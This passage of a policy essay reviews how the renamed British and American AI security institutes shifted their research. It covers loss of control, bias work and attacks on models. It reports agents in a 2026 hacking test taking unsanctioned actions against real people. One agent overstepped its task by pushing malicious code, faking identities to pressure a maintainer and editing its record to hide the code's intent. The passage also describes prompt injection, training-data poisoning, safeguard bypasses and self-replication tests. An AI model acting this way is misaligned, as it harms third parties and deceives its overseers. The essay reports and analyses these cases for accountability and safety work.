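| Loss of control and misbehaving models | 2 | 18 |
| Hacking ability and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Safeguards and attacks on models | 1 | 6 |
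| Influence on people | 1 | 4 |
| Crime | 0 | 3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 |
| Methods, tools, partnerships and other news | 20 | 30 |

Another reader might put some posts in different rows, and several early posts covered many subjects at once. The later period also lasted about twenty months, compared with twelve for the earlier one. But the difference between 18 posts and nine is large enough to show that loss of control became the institute's main published research subject after "safety" was removed from its name.

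This goes against the Center for AI Policy's fear in 2025 that the institute would limit itself to harms with a clear perpetrator. An early sign that it wouldn't came ten days after the announcement, when Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

The institute has since built RepliBench, which measures the abilities a model would need to copy itself without permission. It has also built a test of whether agents can break out of the sealed environments developers run them in. It has tried ten ways of detecting models that deliberately hide what they can do, and has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside work on making AI systems behave as intended, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026 and by then had raised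 £27 million with its partners.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an old simulated network with a new one. Its staff had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

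In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

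On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

The institute had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their test environment. Staff had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that succeeding within the rules appeared impossible. But other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute accepted part of the blame. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live and had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

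Since GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for one of the ten runs, Mythos 5 presumably accounts for the other nine, out of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because some agents built on what an earlier one had left, and most of the actions belonged to one long effort. The institute also couldn't say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

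Even so, this was a test of hacking ability, which clearly fits a security institute's work, and it uncovered deception that nobody had asked for. An institute that tests capable agents for misuse will probably find some loss-of-control problems whether or not its remit mentions them, but it still needs people who will study them. In September the institute ran a fully simulated follow-up test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers outside the scope of its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October the institute published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

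The institute published its report a week after the discovery and named both developers. The British government had a reason to go easy on one of them, Anthropic, because on the day it renamed the institute it also announced a partnership with the company to explore the use of Claude in public services. The report shows no sign of such leniency. The institute also said it intended to have METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, review the incident independently.

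### What the American centre tests

Before the renaming, the British and American institutes published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. CAISI still tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but it appears not to have published a comparable report on an American model since.

AI companies have published some of the institutes' test results. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and in about half of their attempts they could take over the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and later described them, though it chose what to reveal.

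CAISI's own published evaluations have mostly covered Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. It also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. In 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and, with the British institute, one of Kimi K3.

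These tests give companies useful information about models they might adopt. They include scores for American models only for comparison. Outsiders can learn in some detail how a Chinese model failed, but they usually can't learn what CAISI found in an American model before its release. Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. CAISI's record supports him on accountability, but its work on dangerous capabilities has clearly continued.

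It is less clear whether CAISI still works on loss of control. Its researchers have written about agents that cheat in tests, but it has no published programme like the British one. Lutnick's restriction to "demonstrable risks" might have excluded the subject in 2025, when many officials considered it speculative. After the attack on Hugging Face, it would be hard to argue that the risk isn't demonstrable. CAISI may be testing for it privately, but only its unpublished results could show whether it is.

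Britain's institute also decides what to publish, and it depends on developers for early access. Outsiders can't tell how many models it has tested without reporting the results, or whether a developer has delayed a release because of its findings. Even Parliament has had trouble arranging a meeting with it. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complains that the institute left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when members would be away. The request came in July, the same month that the agents misbehaved and the institute moved to a new department. That may explain the delay, but it doesn't make the institute more accountable.

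### Who tests for bias now?

Ethics researchers objected to the British change as soon as Kyle announced it. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. The AI Now Institute (2025) focused on the partnership with the defence laboratory. It saw the British government turning towards military uses of frontier models, and warned that security flaws in these models could themselves endanger the country.

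The institute published little about bias before 2025. In February 2024 it reported that image generators could produce racially biased pictures, but judging by their titles and summaries, none of the 25 posts it published before the renaming was mainly about bias. It continued other research on how AI affects people after the renaming, including studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, and whether the wording of a question makes them more likely to flatter the person asking.

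Other parts of the British government can still deal with everyday harms from AI. Kyle told the committee that his department would continue to address bias through its work on AI assurance and its Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. Britain's equality and data-protection regulators can also act against discriminatory software.

But these were weak substitutes. The challenge had given out less than £500,000 in grants, under 1% of the institute's annual budget, and the regulators don't routinely test frontier models before release. In July 2026 the government broke up Kyle's old department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves the institute and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, and brings work on online safety and disinformation together in the culture department. It doesn't name a department to take over the work on bias.

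### Flaws in the models themselves

"Security" can also mean protecting AI systems from attack. The British government defined "AI security" this way in 2023, and included attacks that exploit how machine learning works. But in 2025 Kyle used the word mainly for protecting the country from people who use AI to make weapons, hack or commit fraud. American officials often use it to mean stopping China from stealing model weights.

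These aims need different work. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort its email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to forward patients' records. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models don't reliably separate instructions from the material they are reading. A programmer can usually fix ordinary software by changing the faulty code, but here the developer may have to retrain the model, add filters that catch only some attacks, or accept the risk. Keeping intruders out of Anthropic or OpenAI would not help the hospital. A government that thinks of AI security mainly as a contest with China could easily neglect such flaws.

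The institutes have studied attacks on AI systems. In October 2025 the British institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data could plant a hidden trigger in a language model. The number barely changed with model size, up to the 13 billion parameters of the largest model tested. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the study doesn't show that an attacker could plant something more dangerous with so few documents. In February 2026 the British institute published an automated method for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended models. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and DeepSeek also dealt with attackers who take over an agent by feeding it instructions.

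The worry about neglect is more justified for the ordinary AI systems that most organisations use. The 2023 British plan covered specialised systems if they could do serious harm, but nearly all the institute's posts since then have been about large general-purpose models. A hospital that wants to know whether its email assistant is safe would find useful methods in those posts, but probably no test of the product it bought.

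### Did the new names save the institutes?

Some people in AI policy think the new names protected the institutes from politicians who disliked the word "safety". The United States provides some evidence for this. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, and the American delegation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025 left out the institute's staff. News reports that month said NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires across the agency. Closing the institute would not have been surprising, but four months later Lutnick renamed it and gave it a list of tasks.

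In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" and attributes it to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. If he is right, this support may have saved the institute under any name, and the new name only made it easier for Lutnick to present the decision as his own. The new name and the new tasks arrived together, so it is hard to tell which of them persuaded the administration.

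The claim is much weaker for Britain. The government had promised to fund the institute for the rest of the decade if it could show a continuing need for the money, and there is no public sign that ministers were considering closure in 2025. The government could probably have kept both the old name and the work on bias.

A year after the US institute was renamed, Trump still gave the NSA a central part in reviewing frontier models.
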